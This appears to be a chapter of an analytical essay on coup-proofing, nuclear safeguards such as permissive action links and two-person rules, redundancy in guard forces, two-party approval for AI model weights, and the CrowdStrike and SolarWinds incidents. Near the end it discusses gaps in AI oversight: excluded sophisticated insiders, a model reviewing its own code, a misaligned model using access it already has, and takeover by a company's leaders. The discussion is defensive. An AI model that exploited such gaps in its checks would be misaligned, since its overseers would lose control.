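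In *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, Bausch (2018) built two formal models motivated by the case of Maliki. In both, a leader must give an army to a general, who fights a war for the whole group and may then use the army against the leader.

In the first model, the leader chooses between an able general and a loyal one, and every coup has the same chance of success. Suppose the able general wins the war 80 percent of the time and then attempts a coup, which succeeds half the time. The loyal general wins 60 percent of the time but never rebels. Victory is worth 100 to each member of the group, and staying in office is worth another 60 to the leader alone.

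| What the leader can expect | Able general | Loyal general |
|---|---|---|
| From the war | 80 | 60 |
| From office, if coups are possible | 30 | 60 |
| Total, if coups are possible | 110 | 120 |
| Total, if coups are impossible | 140 | 120 |

The possibility of a coup makes the leader switch to the worse general. Everyone else loses 20, because they benefit from victory but not from the leader staying in office. More generally, the leader prefers the loyal general whenever the value of office, multiplied by the chance of losing it, exceeds what the able general would add to the war effort.

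In the second model, which concerns rotation, each war makes the general who fights it more skillful, even if he loses, and skill improves his chances both in the next war and in a coup. Suppose he values taking office at 60 and a failed coup at −40. A coup that succeeds with probability *p* is worth attempting when 60*p* is greater than 40(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 40 percent. The leader can keep using the same general until experience brings the general's chances of a successful coup near 40 percent, and then has a reason to appoint someone less experienced. A harsher punishment for failed coups raises the threshold, so the leader can keep good generals longer.

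### What happened in the laboratory

Bausch then had volunteers play both games in groups, with one participant as leader and others as possible generals. In some groups the general could attempt a coup, in others the members elected their leader, and in the rest the leader never changed. Leaders who faced possible coups were more likely than other leaders to choose loyal generals over able ones and to rotate the command.

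Fear of a coup sometimes affected even easy decisions. When the best general came from the leader's own subgroup, the leader didn't have to choose between loyalty and ability. Leaders in the other two treatments nearly always chose that general, while leaders who faced the threat of a coup did so 92.4 percent of the time. Bausch suggests that some of these supposedly loyal generals had already attempted a coup and lost their leaders' trust.

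The experiment shows that the possibility of a coup can by itself lead people to accept a weaker army. This is hard to establish from history because rulers who fear a coup differ from secure ones in many other ways. The effect appeared even though the rules made coup-proofing less attractive than it is in reality, since every round included a war and a leader who fell to a coup kept the earnings from that war.

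The results are less informative about generals. The participants who played them were not clearly more likely to attempt a coup when it had a better chance of success, although the second model assumes that they would be. The numbers are also small, and one leader made 6 of the 21 poor choices in the groups with elections. Bausch also treated a general and the officers he would need as a single actor, so nobody had to find out whom to trust. The experiment therefore tests whether leaders rotate commanders who grow too strong, but not whether rotation breaks up a commander's following.

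### Moving officials or dismissing them

Baturo and Olar studied the effect of rotation on real rulers, using yearly records of 25,745 cabinet members under 402 autocratic leaders in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. For each year they calculated the share of the cabinet that the ruler had dismissed and the share that he had reshuffled into different posts. Ministers who left and later returned counted as reshuffled, even Mobutu's foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, who was sentenced to death in 1977 and was foreign minister again in 1979. The main results hold when such departures count as dismissals.

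As the share of ministers dismissed rises from its lowest to its highest value, a ruler's estimated risk of losing office in the following year rises from 6.5 to about 23.5 percent. For reshuffles, the risk falls from 12 to 4 percent. Few rulers move between these extremes. Rulers who lasted more than ten years dismissed an average of 18 percent of their ministers a year, and those who lost office sooner dismissed 32 percent. In the study's main model, a difference of that size raises the odds of losing office by about a quarter.

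Dismissals were also associated with more coup attempts, an increase of about 4.5 percentage points. Reshuffles had no clear effect on attempts, which weakens the case for rotation as protection against coups. Reshuffling ministers may help a ruler survive in some other way. When mass protests followed a rigged election in Belarus in 2020, President Alexander Lukashenko moved the officials who had failed to foresee them to other jobs. The only significant figure in the regime to defect was a former culture minister. Of the eight men who had headed Lukashenko's security service since 1994, seven went on to another important post and one retired. Officials who expect to be given another post have less reason to abandon a ruler in a crisis.

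Baturo and Olar acknowledge that such data cannot prove cause and effect. A ruler who is already in trouble may dismiss more people, although Baturo and Olar controlled for protests, failed coups and several other signs of trouble. They also tested whether either practice predicted a ruler's death from natural causes, which it should not, and found that it did not. Most of their evidence concerns ministers, and many ministers, such as those for agriculture, command no troops.

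### When removal provokes a coup

On July 24, 2023, President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided at a cabinet meeting to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani. Two days later Tchiani overthrew him. In Angola, Interior Minister Nito Alves lost his post in 1976 but kept his rank in the ruling party for months, which gave him time to find other officials who also expected to be removed. His coup failed only because Cuban troops intervened. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the Soviet secret police chief, helped lead the 1991 coup attempt against Gorbachev after learning that he was about to be replaced.

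An officer who expects to be dismissed has less to lose from a failed coup. In the example from Bausch's second model, the general needed a 40 percent chance of success because he could keep his position by doing nothing. If he now expects to be dismissed, with a payoff of −30, a coup is worth attempting when 60*p* − 40(1 − *p*) is greater than −30, or when his chance of success is above 10 percent. A generous pension would raise the threshold again, but he may not believe the offer. *Rulers and Generals* argues that autocrats cannot guarantee a fired general a comfortable retirement, because they may later decide to kill him for fear that he will return in a coup.

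Rulers therefore tend to purge during a lull, when a coup is unlikely, much as Hafez al-Assad waited until Rifaat was abroad to break up the Defense Companies. *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (Braithwaite and Sudduth, 2016) cites Sudduth's evidence for this pattern. A lull can follow a failed coup. Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues confirmed in a replication that autocrats remove ministers, especially high-ranking ones in strategic posts, after failed coups. Baturo and Olar found that dismissals at such times did not endanger the ruler.

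Sudduth reports that a military purge within the past three years reduces the likelihood that a leader is overthrown by nearly 13 percent. Purged officers lose their troops and their access to one another, which makes a coup harder to organize. But the figure probably overstates the benefit, because some rulers purge only when the risk of a coup is already low. Niger's President Mohamed Bazoum did not wait for the risk to fall before trying to dismiss the officer whose troops guarded him.

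### The removal of Zhang Youxia

On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, who ranked second only to President Xi Jinping in the military hierarchy. General Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, was also under investigation. The Communist Party's leadership expelled both men on September 21. In October the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, including Zhang and Liu, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026).

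The official reasons were corruption and disloyalty to the party. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that the two had formed "self-serving cliques" and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion. The case went to military prosecutors.

Zhang's removal may also have been coup-proofing, given his long career at the top. He had sat on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, since 2012. Sudduth argues that a respected and experienced officer who holds a powerful post for long is a risk even if he seems harmless at first, because he can gather followers and allies. Liu reportedly served under Zhang in border fighting with Vietnam in the 1980s, according to MP-IDSA's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power*. Erickson (2026), in *Zhang Youxia's Road(s) to Removal Under Xi*, lists three grounds on which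 Xi removes officers: graft, rival patronage networks, and falling short of his goals or questioning them. Erickson thinks the last two fit Zhang, although the formal charge was graft.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Sudduth herself calls Xi's motive unclear. RUSI's *Cheka with Chinese Characteristics* points out that without an independent judicial process, outsiders can only guess whether the cause was corruption, a coup plot or a dispute over Taiwan. China Leadership Monitor warns that the authorities may manufacture such charges to justify political removals. If so, the charge of forming cliques, which the coup-proofing explanation relies on, is no more reliable than the charge of bribery. The two charges also overlap, since an officer who sells promotions gains both money and a following.

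Xi's earlier treatment of Zhang also does not look like a policy of moving powerful officers before they become entrenched. The Irish Times' *Why has China purged its highest-ranked general* (2026) notes that observers had regarded Zhang as a close ally of Xi and untouchable. In 2022 Xi kept him on at 72, past the customary retirement age of 68.

No coup attempt is publicly known to have followed, which fits the finding that rulers purge when the army cannot retaliate. By then Xi had removed five of the commission's six generals since 2022. The purge also removed two of China's few senior commanders with combat experience, and Sudduth expects developing younger replacements to take several years.

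### Ties that survive a transfer

After a left-wing coalition won Spain's election in February 1936, the new government moved generals it distrusted away from key posts. It sent Francisco Franco to the Canary Islands and Emilio Mola to a smaller command in Pamplona. The transfers did not stop Mola from leading a conspiracy against the government, and in July the army split.

In *Why do People Follow Leaders?*, Calafate, Carvalho and Salgado (2025) traced the choices of about five thousand officers. They compared men who had held the same posting a few years apart, some under a commander who later rebelled and others under commanders who had since retired. Those who had served under a future rebel were 13 percentage points more likely to join the rebellion, even though he no longer had authority over them. Former commanders influenced officers as much as current ones did.

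Calafate and colleagues found two reasons for this. Officers knew which side their old commanders had taken and used that to predict who would win. They also expected a victorious former commander to promote them. Transfers don't remove either reason, and frequent ones may even spread a general's influence. A general who has held five posts with 40 officers in each has 200 former subordinates, perhaps scattered across many garrisons. Distance helped the government somewhat, since rebel leaders had twice as much influence on former subordinates stationed nearby as on those farther away.

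Rotation therefore protects a ruler to the extent that the threat comes from a commander's personal ties and moving him breaks them. He takes his skill, reputation and ambitions to the next post, much as a reassigned AI model would keep the dispositions it acquired in training. Ties can also survive the move, as in Spain, where many officers were still ready to follow their old commander.

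## Nuclear weapons: two-person rules and permissive action links

A colonel who wants to overthrow a government needs many other officers to follow him, and a ruler can make them hard to recruit. Using a nuclear weapon takes far fewer people, and one pilot or a small missile crew could kill more people than any coup. Governments with nuclear weapons have also had to worry about coups. In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers in a revolt against President Charles de Gaulle. Before the revolt ended, France exploded a nuclear device in the Algerian desert, reportedly so that the rebels could not capture it.

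Governments want their nuclear weapons to work whenever the leadership orders their use, and never otherwise. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, calls this the "always-never" posture. The two aims conflict because each extra lock or approval makes a weapon harder to use without permission but also makes a valid order more likely to fail. Saddam Hussein faced a similar conflict, because the restrictions that kept his army from rebelling also kept it from fighting well.

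### Kennedy's order of 1962

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. American law required the United States to keep control of these weapons, but its control was sometimes only nominal. Late that year, a group from the congressional committee on atomic energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. On one runway they found an armed aircraft ready to take off with an allied pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

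President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies in Europe until there were plans to put locks on them, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The locks, called permissive action links, are inside the weapons and prevent anyone from arming them without a code held elsewhere.

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to the NATO alliance in Europe. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a review a week earlier. It listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

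1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Existing precautions already achieved part of the first. The fourth required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to get around the lock, and nobody had developed one yet. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from acting on their own.

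Wiesner gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the most expensive, which Wiesner expected to cost $23.4 million and to take until August 1964. It covered weapons in both American and allied hands, so it also guarded against unauthorized use by American officers.

The program began quickly in March 1963, when the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put it ahead of other work. But in August, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until a feasibility report was ready. Even in Europe, the work took much longer than planned. When two NATO members quarreled in 1974, the American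 defense secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no permissive action links. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks.

### How the lock works

Public histories explain the principle of permissive action links but not the exact wiring, which is secret. A bomb needs a strong pulse of electricity to explode, and it builds up the charge for that pulse while it is being armed. The lock holds a switch open in the arming circuit, so the charge cannot build up until someone enters the right number. For bombs that could not easily be fitted with the electromechanical lock of 1962, Wiesner's plan was to put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Troops were to keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

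The first locks used codes of three or four digits, and later ones used six or twelve. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tried one every five seconds would get through all of them in about 14 hours. Later designs therefore limit the number of wrong tries. If a weapon disabled itself after ten wrong codes (an invented number), a thief would have a one in a thousand chance of guessing a four-digit code and a one in a hundred billion chance of guessing a twelve-digit code.

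A thief might also open the weapon and wire around the lock, so designers buried the lock deep inside the warhead and enclosed it in a protective skin. Tampering with such a weapon disables it, and only the weapons plant can repair it. This largely achieves the fourth aim on Wiesner's list.

None of this helps if the people guarding the weapon also know the code. Wiesner noted that the code could be held at any level of command, even by the American custodian beside the bomb. If the custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready as it was without the lock, and about as easy for him to misuse. If only a distant headquarters held it, the custodian couldn't misuse the weapon, but he also couldn't use it if the radio failed. A crew still needs an authentic order to fire even if it has the code, and it can't carry out that order without the code.

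Presidential guards can have ambitions or take bribes, so a ruler who builds up a guard creates another armed force that might turn on him, as Hafez al-Assad did with the Defense Companies. Strengthening a lock on a weapon avoids that risk, but the ruler still has to trust whoever holds the codes and whoever maintains the lock.

The American military resisted permissive action links for years. It came to accept them partly because commanders could move locked weapons out of storage in a crisis with less fear of losing control of them. According to the website War on the Rocks, the danger of unauthorized launch grows after a first limited nuclear strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that is hard to reconcile with tight control.

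### The two-person rule and the president

The two-person rule requires two authorized people for a dangerous act, so that neither can do it alone. It applies to maintenance and storage as well as launching. Each person has to know the procedure well enough to notice when the other does something wrong.

A Minuteman crew is two officers in an underground launch center. Both check that a launch order is authentic, then turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally the crew of a second launch center has to do the same before a missile will fire. Bunn notes that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons follow a three-man rule. American missile submarines long had no permissive action links, because an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine at sea and radio contact was unreliable. Instead, a launch required several keys and the cooperation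 of much of the crew.

Trotsky's commissars also had to countersign orders, but many knew too little about war to tell a foolish order from a treasonous one. Two launch officers have the same training, so either can judge what the other is doing. They also have the same commanders and habits, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

Neither the lock nor the two-person rule stops the president from ordering a nuclear attack. According to the blog Restricted Data, only the president can authorize an American nuclear attack, although he can extend that authority to others. The codes he carries prove his identity. The officers who receive his order check whether it is authentic but don't judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course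 and later discharged him.

Officers may refuse an illegal order, but they would have to judge its legality within minutes and with little information. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) lists ambiguity about legality and the fragility of norms among the problems with American launch authority. Coup-proofing has the same gap, since it protects a ruler from his subordinates but does not stop him from abusing his own power.

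### What a second key costs

Suppose that each keyholder has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning that he would help to use the weapon without permission. Each also has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when a valid order arrives, perhaps because he is dead or out of contact. If the keyholders are independent of one another, the rule for how many must agree determines both risks:

| Rule | Wrongful use | Blocked order |
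|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |

When both keyholders must agree, wrongful use requires two corrupt people, so its chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. A valid order goes through only if both are available, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, so 9.75 percent of valid orders fail. The second key makes wrongful use twenty times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that a valid order is blocked.

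Adding a third keyholder and letting any two of the three authorize use lowers the risk of blockage again. Wrongful use then requires either exactly two corrupt keyholders (3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125 percent) or three (0.05³, or 0.0125 percent), for a total of 0.725 percent. Blockage is equally likely, because an order fails only when at least two of the three are unavailable. Both risks are about 85 percent lower than with a single keyholder. But wrongful use is almost three times as likely as with two keyholders who must agree, so a government has to decide whether a much more reliable response justifies the added risk.

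During the Cold War, American leaders worried a great deal about blockage. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, describes declassified studies that concluded a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending orders (Blair 2014). Presidents responded by authorizing some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Dwight Eisenhower did so for commanders on the front lines, who might have had no time to call Washington if Soviet tanks had entered Western Europe. Like the "either of two" rule in the table, this made an order less likely to be blocked because more people could act, but it also meant more people might act wrongly.

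The benefit of requiring several keyholders depends heavily on their independence. Suppose that half of each keyholder's 5 percent risk of corruption comes from a shared cause that affects all of them at once. The chance of wrongful use then rises from 0.25 percent to about 2.6 percent when two keyholders must both agree, and from 0.725 percent to about 2.7 percent when any two of three must agree. The shared cause might be a conspiracy or a forged order that deceives everyone. If one AI system advised all the keyholders, its advice could also be a shared cause.

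The same can happen with blockage. Three keyholders in one building might all die in a single attack, so a government that wants two of the three to survive has to keep them apart. But then they need reliable communications, which an enemy can also attack.

### The zeros in the Minuteman launch centers

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, recounted a conversation with Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. McNamara said he had personally made sure that the Minuteman force got coded locks, which he considered essential. He said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had installed the locks but set them to eight zeros. The launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialed in any other digit.

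Blair thought the command worried less about unauthorized launches than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. He left the Air Force in 1974 and pressed it to use the locks, partly because terrorists might seize a launch center. The Air Force began using them in 1977.

After the story spread widely, the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman (unlock it so that it will respond to a launch command) or to launch one. Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own technical manuals. According to a manual in force in 1973, the eight code switches will normally be set to zeros. Its launch checklist includes a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. The 1978 edition adds that step.

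The strongest evidence in Blair's reply comes from the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. According to that history, the command had to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. After that, crews received the code as part of the launch order. So before 1977, a crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles.

The Air Force's denial may still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel, so the signal that reached the missile may not have consisted of zeros. But a complicated code stored inside the launch center would have protected the missiles no better than eight zeros, because anyone who could reach the switch could send it.

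Even with the lock codes set to zeros, one rogue officer could not have started a war. A launch also required simultaneous key turns, access to locked safes and verified codes, according to HuffPost, which cites the Air Force's museum. A working coded lock would have mattered if these safeguards had failed, for example if whole crews had conspired or attackers had forced them to cooperate. Minuteman crews lacked this extra barrier, which McNamara believed he had put in place, for about fifteen years.

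McNamara relied on one command for his information about the lock, much as Bakr and Saddam relied on one security service for all their information about plots before June 1973. The command chose the lock's setting and reported on it to Washington, and it would also have taken the blame if a missile had failed to launch. An inspector from another service, with a copy of the checklist, could have discovered the problem in an afternoon.

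The 1977 change resulted from an effort to save money. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant the remaining ones would be on duty more often. To give them some rest, it decided to let one officer sleep while the other watched the controls. This weakened the two-person rule, so the command needed a technical safeguard to compensate. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along and the Air Force had ignored it. If so, the two-person rule, like the lock, had been weaker in practice than on paper.

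### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan warned in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire for three reasons: failures that affect the whole system at once; "social shirking", in which people take less care because they expect others to do the work; and overconfidence, which leads organizations to take new risks.

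An aircraft with several engines illustrates shared failures. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains that an additional engine makes it less likely that all the engines will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. To use invented figures, suppose each engine has a 1 percent chance of stopping and a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal fire. With one engine, the risk of a crash is about 1.1 percent. A second engine lowers it to about 0.21 percent, but a third raises it to about 0.3 percent because almost all the remaining risk comes from fire.

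A single traitor could defeat a guard force, and larger forces are more likely to include one. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of working for the attackers, a force of five has about a 5 percent chance of including a traitor and a force of twenty about an 18 percent chance. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. As Bunn argued, though, a large force can survive one traitor more easily than a small one, so a higher chance of having a traitor does not by itself make the force weaker.

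Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. One guard working alone stops an attack 75 percent of the time, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60 percent effective each, and the chance that at least one of them stops the attack is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. The chance falls to 83 percent with three guards, 76 percent with four, 56 percent with five and zero with six.

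Bunn objected that this result depends on assuming that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by a fixed amount. If each new guard makes the others 15 percent less effective than they were, protection peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5 percent, protection approaches 100 percent. Guards may also become braver in larger numbers. Some at American power plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data showing which of these assumptions was right, and suggested collecting some from mock attacks.

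He also added three points in Sagan's favor. Facilities that need more guards quickly may make current guards work longer hours, which tires them, or may vet and train recruits less carefully. Facilities worried about profits may also hold down pay and benefits, which can leave guards feeling less valued.

Ghaffarzadegan turned Sagan's three reasons into a computer simulation. In one version, managers hire guards whenever security seems too low, but their ability to supervise guards stays the same. Security improves at first and then declines before it reaches the desired level, because infiltrators find it easier to join a force that nobody can supervise properly. The managers respond by hiring more guards until they run out of money. Shirking makes this worse. Overconfidence does not cause a decline by itself, but it leaves the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation shows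 that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but most of its assumptions come from Sagan, so it cannot show how strong these effects are in real guard forces.

The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence for Sagan's other two reasons. A scandal in the missile force shows how people who are supposed to check one another can fail together. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* recounts that in 2014 Air Force investigators looking into drug use found 34 officers who had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. The Air Force eventually decertified 92 launch officers. Officers who conceal one another's cheating may also overlook one another's violations of the two-person rule. The Strategic Air Command's decision to let one officer sleep once a better lock was in place resembles overconfidence, because it gave up some of the added safety. The two changes together may still have improved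 security, since the old lock had protected almost nothing.

Sagan's warning about traitors applies less to keyholders than to guards, because any added guard could let attackers in, while an added keyholder whose approval is required could refuse a traitor's request but not grant access alone. Shirking, however, affects both. Suppose two people can each request access to something dangerous and the other has to approve. As before, each has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt. If an honest colleague always catches a bad request, wrongful access requires two corrupt people and has a 0.25 percent chance. If the honest colleague approves 60 percent of bad requests without checking them properly, the chance is 0.25 percent plus 60 percent of 9.5 percent (the chance that exactly one is corrupt), or about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent for one person with sole access. On these figures, adding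 a second person improves security only if an honest colleague catches more than half of the bad requests.

### Two-party approval for AI model weights

AI developers have adopted a version of the two-person rule for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior. Someone who copied the weights could run the model on other computers without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights is a form of multi-party authorization, in which several parties must approve an action before it can happen.

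In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced a two-person rule for access to model weights as part of a security standard for its more capable models. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Someone who steals one employee's account should therefore not be able to reach the weights with it alone, and investigators have fewer periods of access to examine if something goes wrong.

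The rule was one of more than 100 security controls Anthropic announced. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a low enough limit would make copying them slow, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary and said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

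Under the standard, Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. These are the people who could abuse the approval procedure. Requiring a second person should make abuse harder, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections would hold against them. For preventing a takeover by a few people inside an AI company, this exclusion matters more than the number of controls.

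Two-party approval also protects weights less completely than a permissive action link protects a bomb. A thief who steals a modern bomb still has to defeat its lock, and the bomb can explode only once. Approval for weights has to work every time, because a thief who obtains usable weights can copy them any number of times and the developer cannot revoke a permission that has already expired.

The second approver must also be independent of the first. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code that protects its weights. It also uses its AI model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, and Claude may catch mistakes that a tired engineer would miss. But if Claude also wrote the change, its review is less independent than one by a person or a different model, because whatever led Claude to make a mistake may also keep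 Claude from noticing it.

Digital approvals also depend on sound cryptography, since an attacker who can forge a digital signature may be able to forge an approval. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported that AI agents had lowered the cost of forging signatures made with an outdated key length, though longer keys remain secure.

A rule about access to weights covers only one route to a takeover. It does not control what people ask a running model to do, so a company's leaders could misuse a model without copying its weights. Some researchers have therefore proposed requiring several approvals for orders to military AI as well. The rule also does not constrain what a misaligned model does through access it already has. If a chief executive can change the rule or dismiss anyone who refuses to approve a request, the second approver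 offers little more protection against the executive than a launch officer does against the president.

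## The CrowdStrike outage and the risk of everyone using the same software

Institutions that use the same software can all fail from one cause. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

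### One missing value

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of intruders. The part that runs on each computer, called the sensor, receives two kinds of updates. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff. Between versions, it sends small files describing new attack patterns for the sensor to detect. These files have to arrive quickly to be useful, and in July 2024 CrowdStrike did not release them in stages.

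CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature added in February 2024 to detect abuse of the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a pattern file could have the sensor check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the sensor never checked it. One of two new patterns sent out on July 19 required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read a twenty-first value, it went past the end of its list into memory it could not use and crashed.

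Several checks should have caught the error. The automated tests used twelve fixed cases, all with the wildcard. A program called the Content Validator inspected each file before release, but it relied on the mistaken definition and so also expected 21 values. The sensor also lacked a routine check against reading past the end of a list.

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer rather than just one program. It also loads early when the computer starts, to catch malicious software that does the same. Many computers therefore crashed again every time they restarted.

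### Who went down and who kept working

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the release of the file to 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal to 05:27. Windows computers that had a recent sensor and were online during those 78 minutes could receive it. As a precaution, customers could choose to run a sensor one or two versions old, but this choice did not apply to the pattern files, so customers who had made it got the faulty file too.

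Microsoft explains the wide damage by the kind of customer CrowdStrike had, namely large organizations that run many critical services.

Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed, because most could not stay on long enough to download a correction. The remedy, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, was to start each computer in safe mode, with only essential software running, and delete the file. A technician often had to do this in person, and on encrypted computers also had to enter a long recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes (an invented figure), fixing 10,000 computers would take 2,500 hours, or 50 hours for each of 50 technicians. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on July 22. By July 29, about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online.

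Mac and Linux computers kept working, as did Windows computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes. China escaped most of the disruption because few organizations there used CrowdStrike. The American Hospital Association reported that the effects varied among hospitals and health systems. Much of this variation was luck, since few of these organizations had chosen their computers or suppliers with such an outage in mind.

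### The SolarWinds attack

A shared supplier can also spread an attack. SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that monitors computer networks, and many American government agencies used it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by congressional auditors, recounts that Russia's foreign intelligence service got into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders planted a program on the system that turns source code into the finished product, and that program inserted malicious code during the conversion. They didn't change the company's stored source code, so an engineer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. The intruders tested the method in October 2019 and used it in versions of Orion released between March and June 2020. Customers installed the malicious code as part of an ordinary update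 from a company they trusted.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the infected Orion update. SolarWinds estimates that the spies hacked fewer than 100 of them. The company had reason to prefer a low figure, but the FBI also counted only nine federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organizations. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran Orion on a server without internet access, where the malicious code could not contact its makers. The spies chose not to hack most of the remaining customers.

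The SolarWinds intruders had good reason to be selective, because each additional break-in took work and gave another security team a chance to notice. Stubbs and Satter of Reuters reported that the spying went unnoticed for almost nine months. It ended after the security company FireEye, one of the victims, investigated a break-in on its own network. SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* reports that the government could not say conclusively afterward that the intruders were gone. The CrowdStrike failure, by contrast, was obvious within minutes, and everyone knew which file to delete.

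The number of victims was small because of the spies' aims, so it is weak evidence of how much damage the same access could have done. Someone trying to seize power quickly would care less about being discovered and might use thousands of entry points in a single night.

Falcon and Orion both had unusually broad access to the systems they monitored. That access made them attractive to attackers and dangerous when they failed.

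### The case against monoculture

Security experts had warned two decades earlier that when many institutions rely on the same software, one flaw can expose them all. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called the dominance of Microsoft Windows a monoculture, the term for farmland planted with a single crop. Windows then accounted for 94 percent of the operating systems sold to American consumers.

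They describe two ways an attack can threaten a whole society. It may hit a unique and indispensable system, such as the computers that control air traffic, but a government can assign experts to guard those. Or it may spread by itself from one computer to the next. Ordinary users cannot be expected to stop such an attack, and a malicious program that has broken into one Windows computer can break into almost all the others in the same way. Backup computers protect against random faults, such as a failed disk, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw they all share, so Geer and colleagues wanted governments to break the monoculture by promoting a variety of systems.

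Critics had a reason to discount the report because the trade association that published it had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings. Dan Geer, the report's lead author, lost his job at the consulting firm @Stake after it was published, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The 2024 outage supports the argument only in part. More than 99 percent of Windows computers kept running, so the dominance of Windows was not enough to cause a general failure. CrowdStrike was also far from a monopoly in its own market, but a supplier with a modest share can still disrupt a country if many of that country's airlines and hospitals are customers. CrowdStrike delivered the faulty file directly to each affected computer, so the file did not have to spread from one computer to the next.

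### Schneier, Ranum and the price of variety

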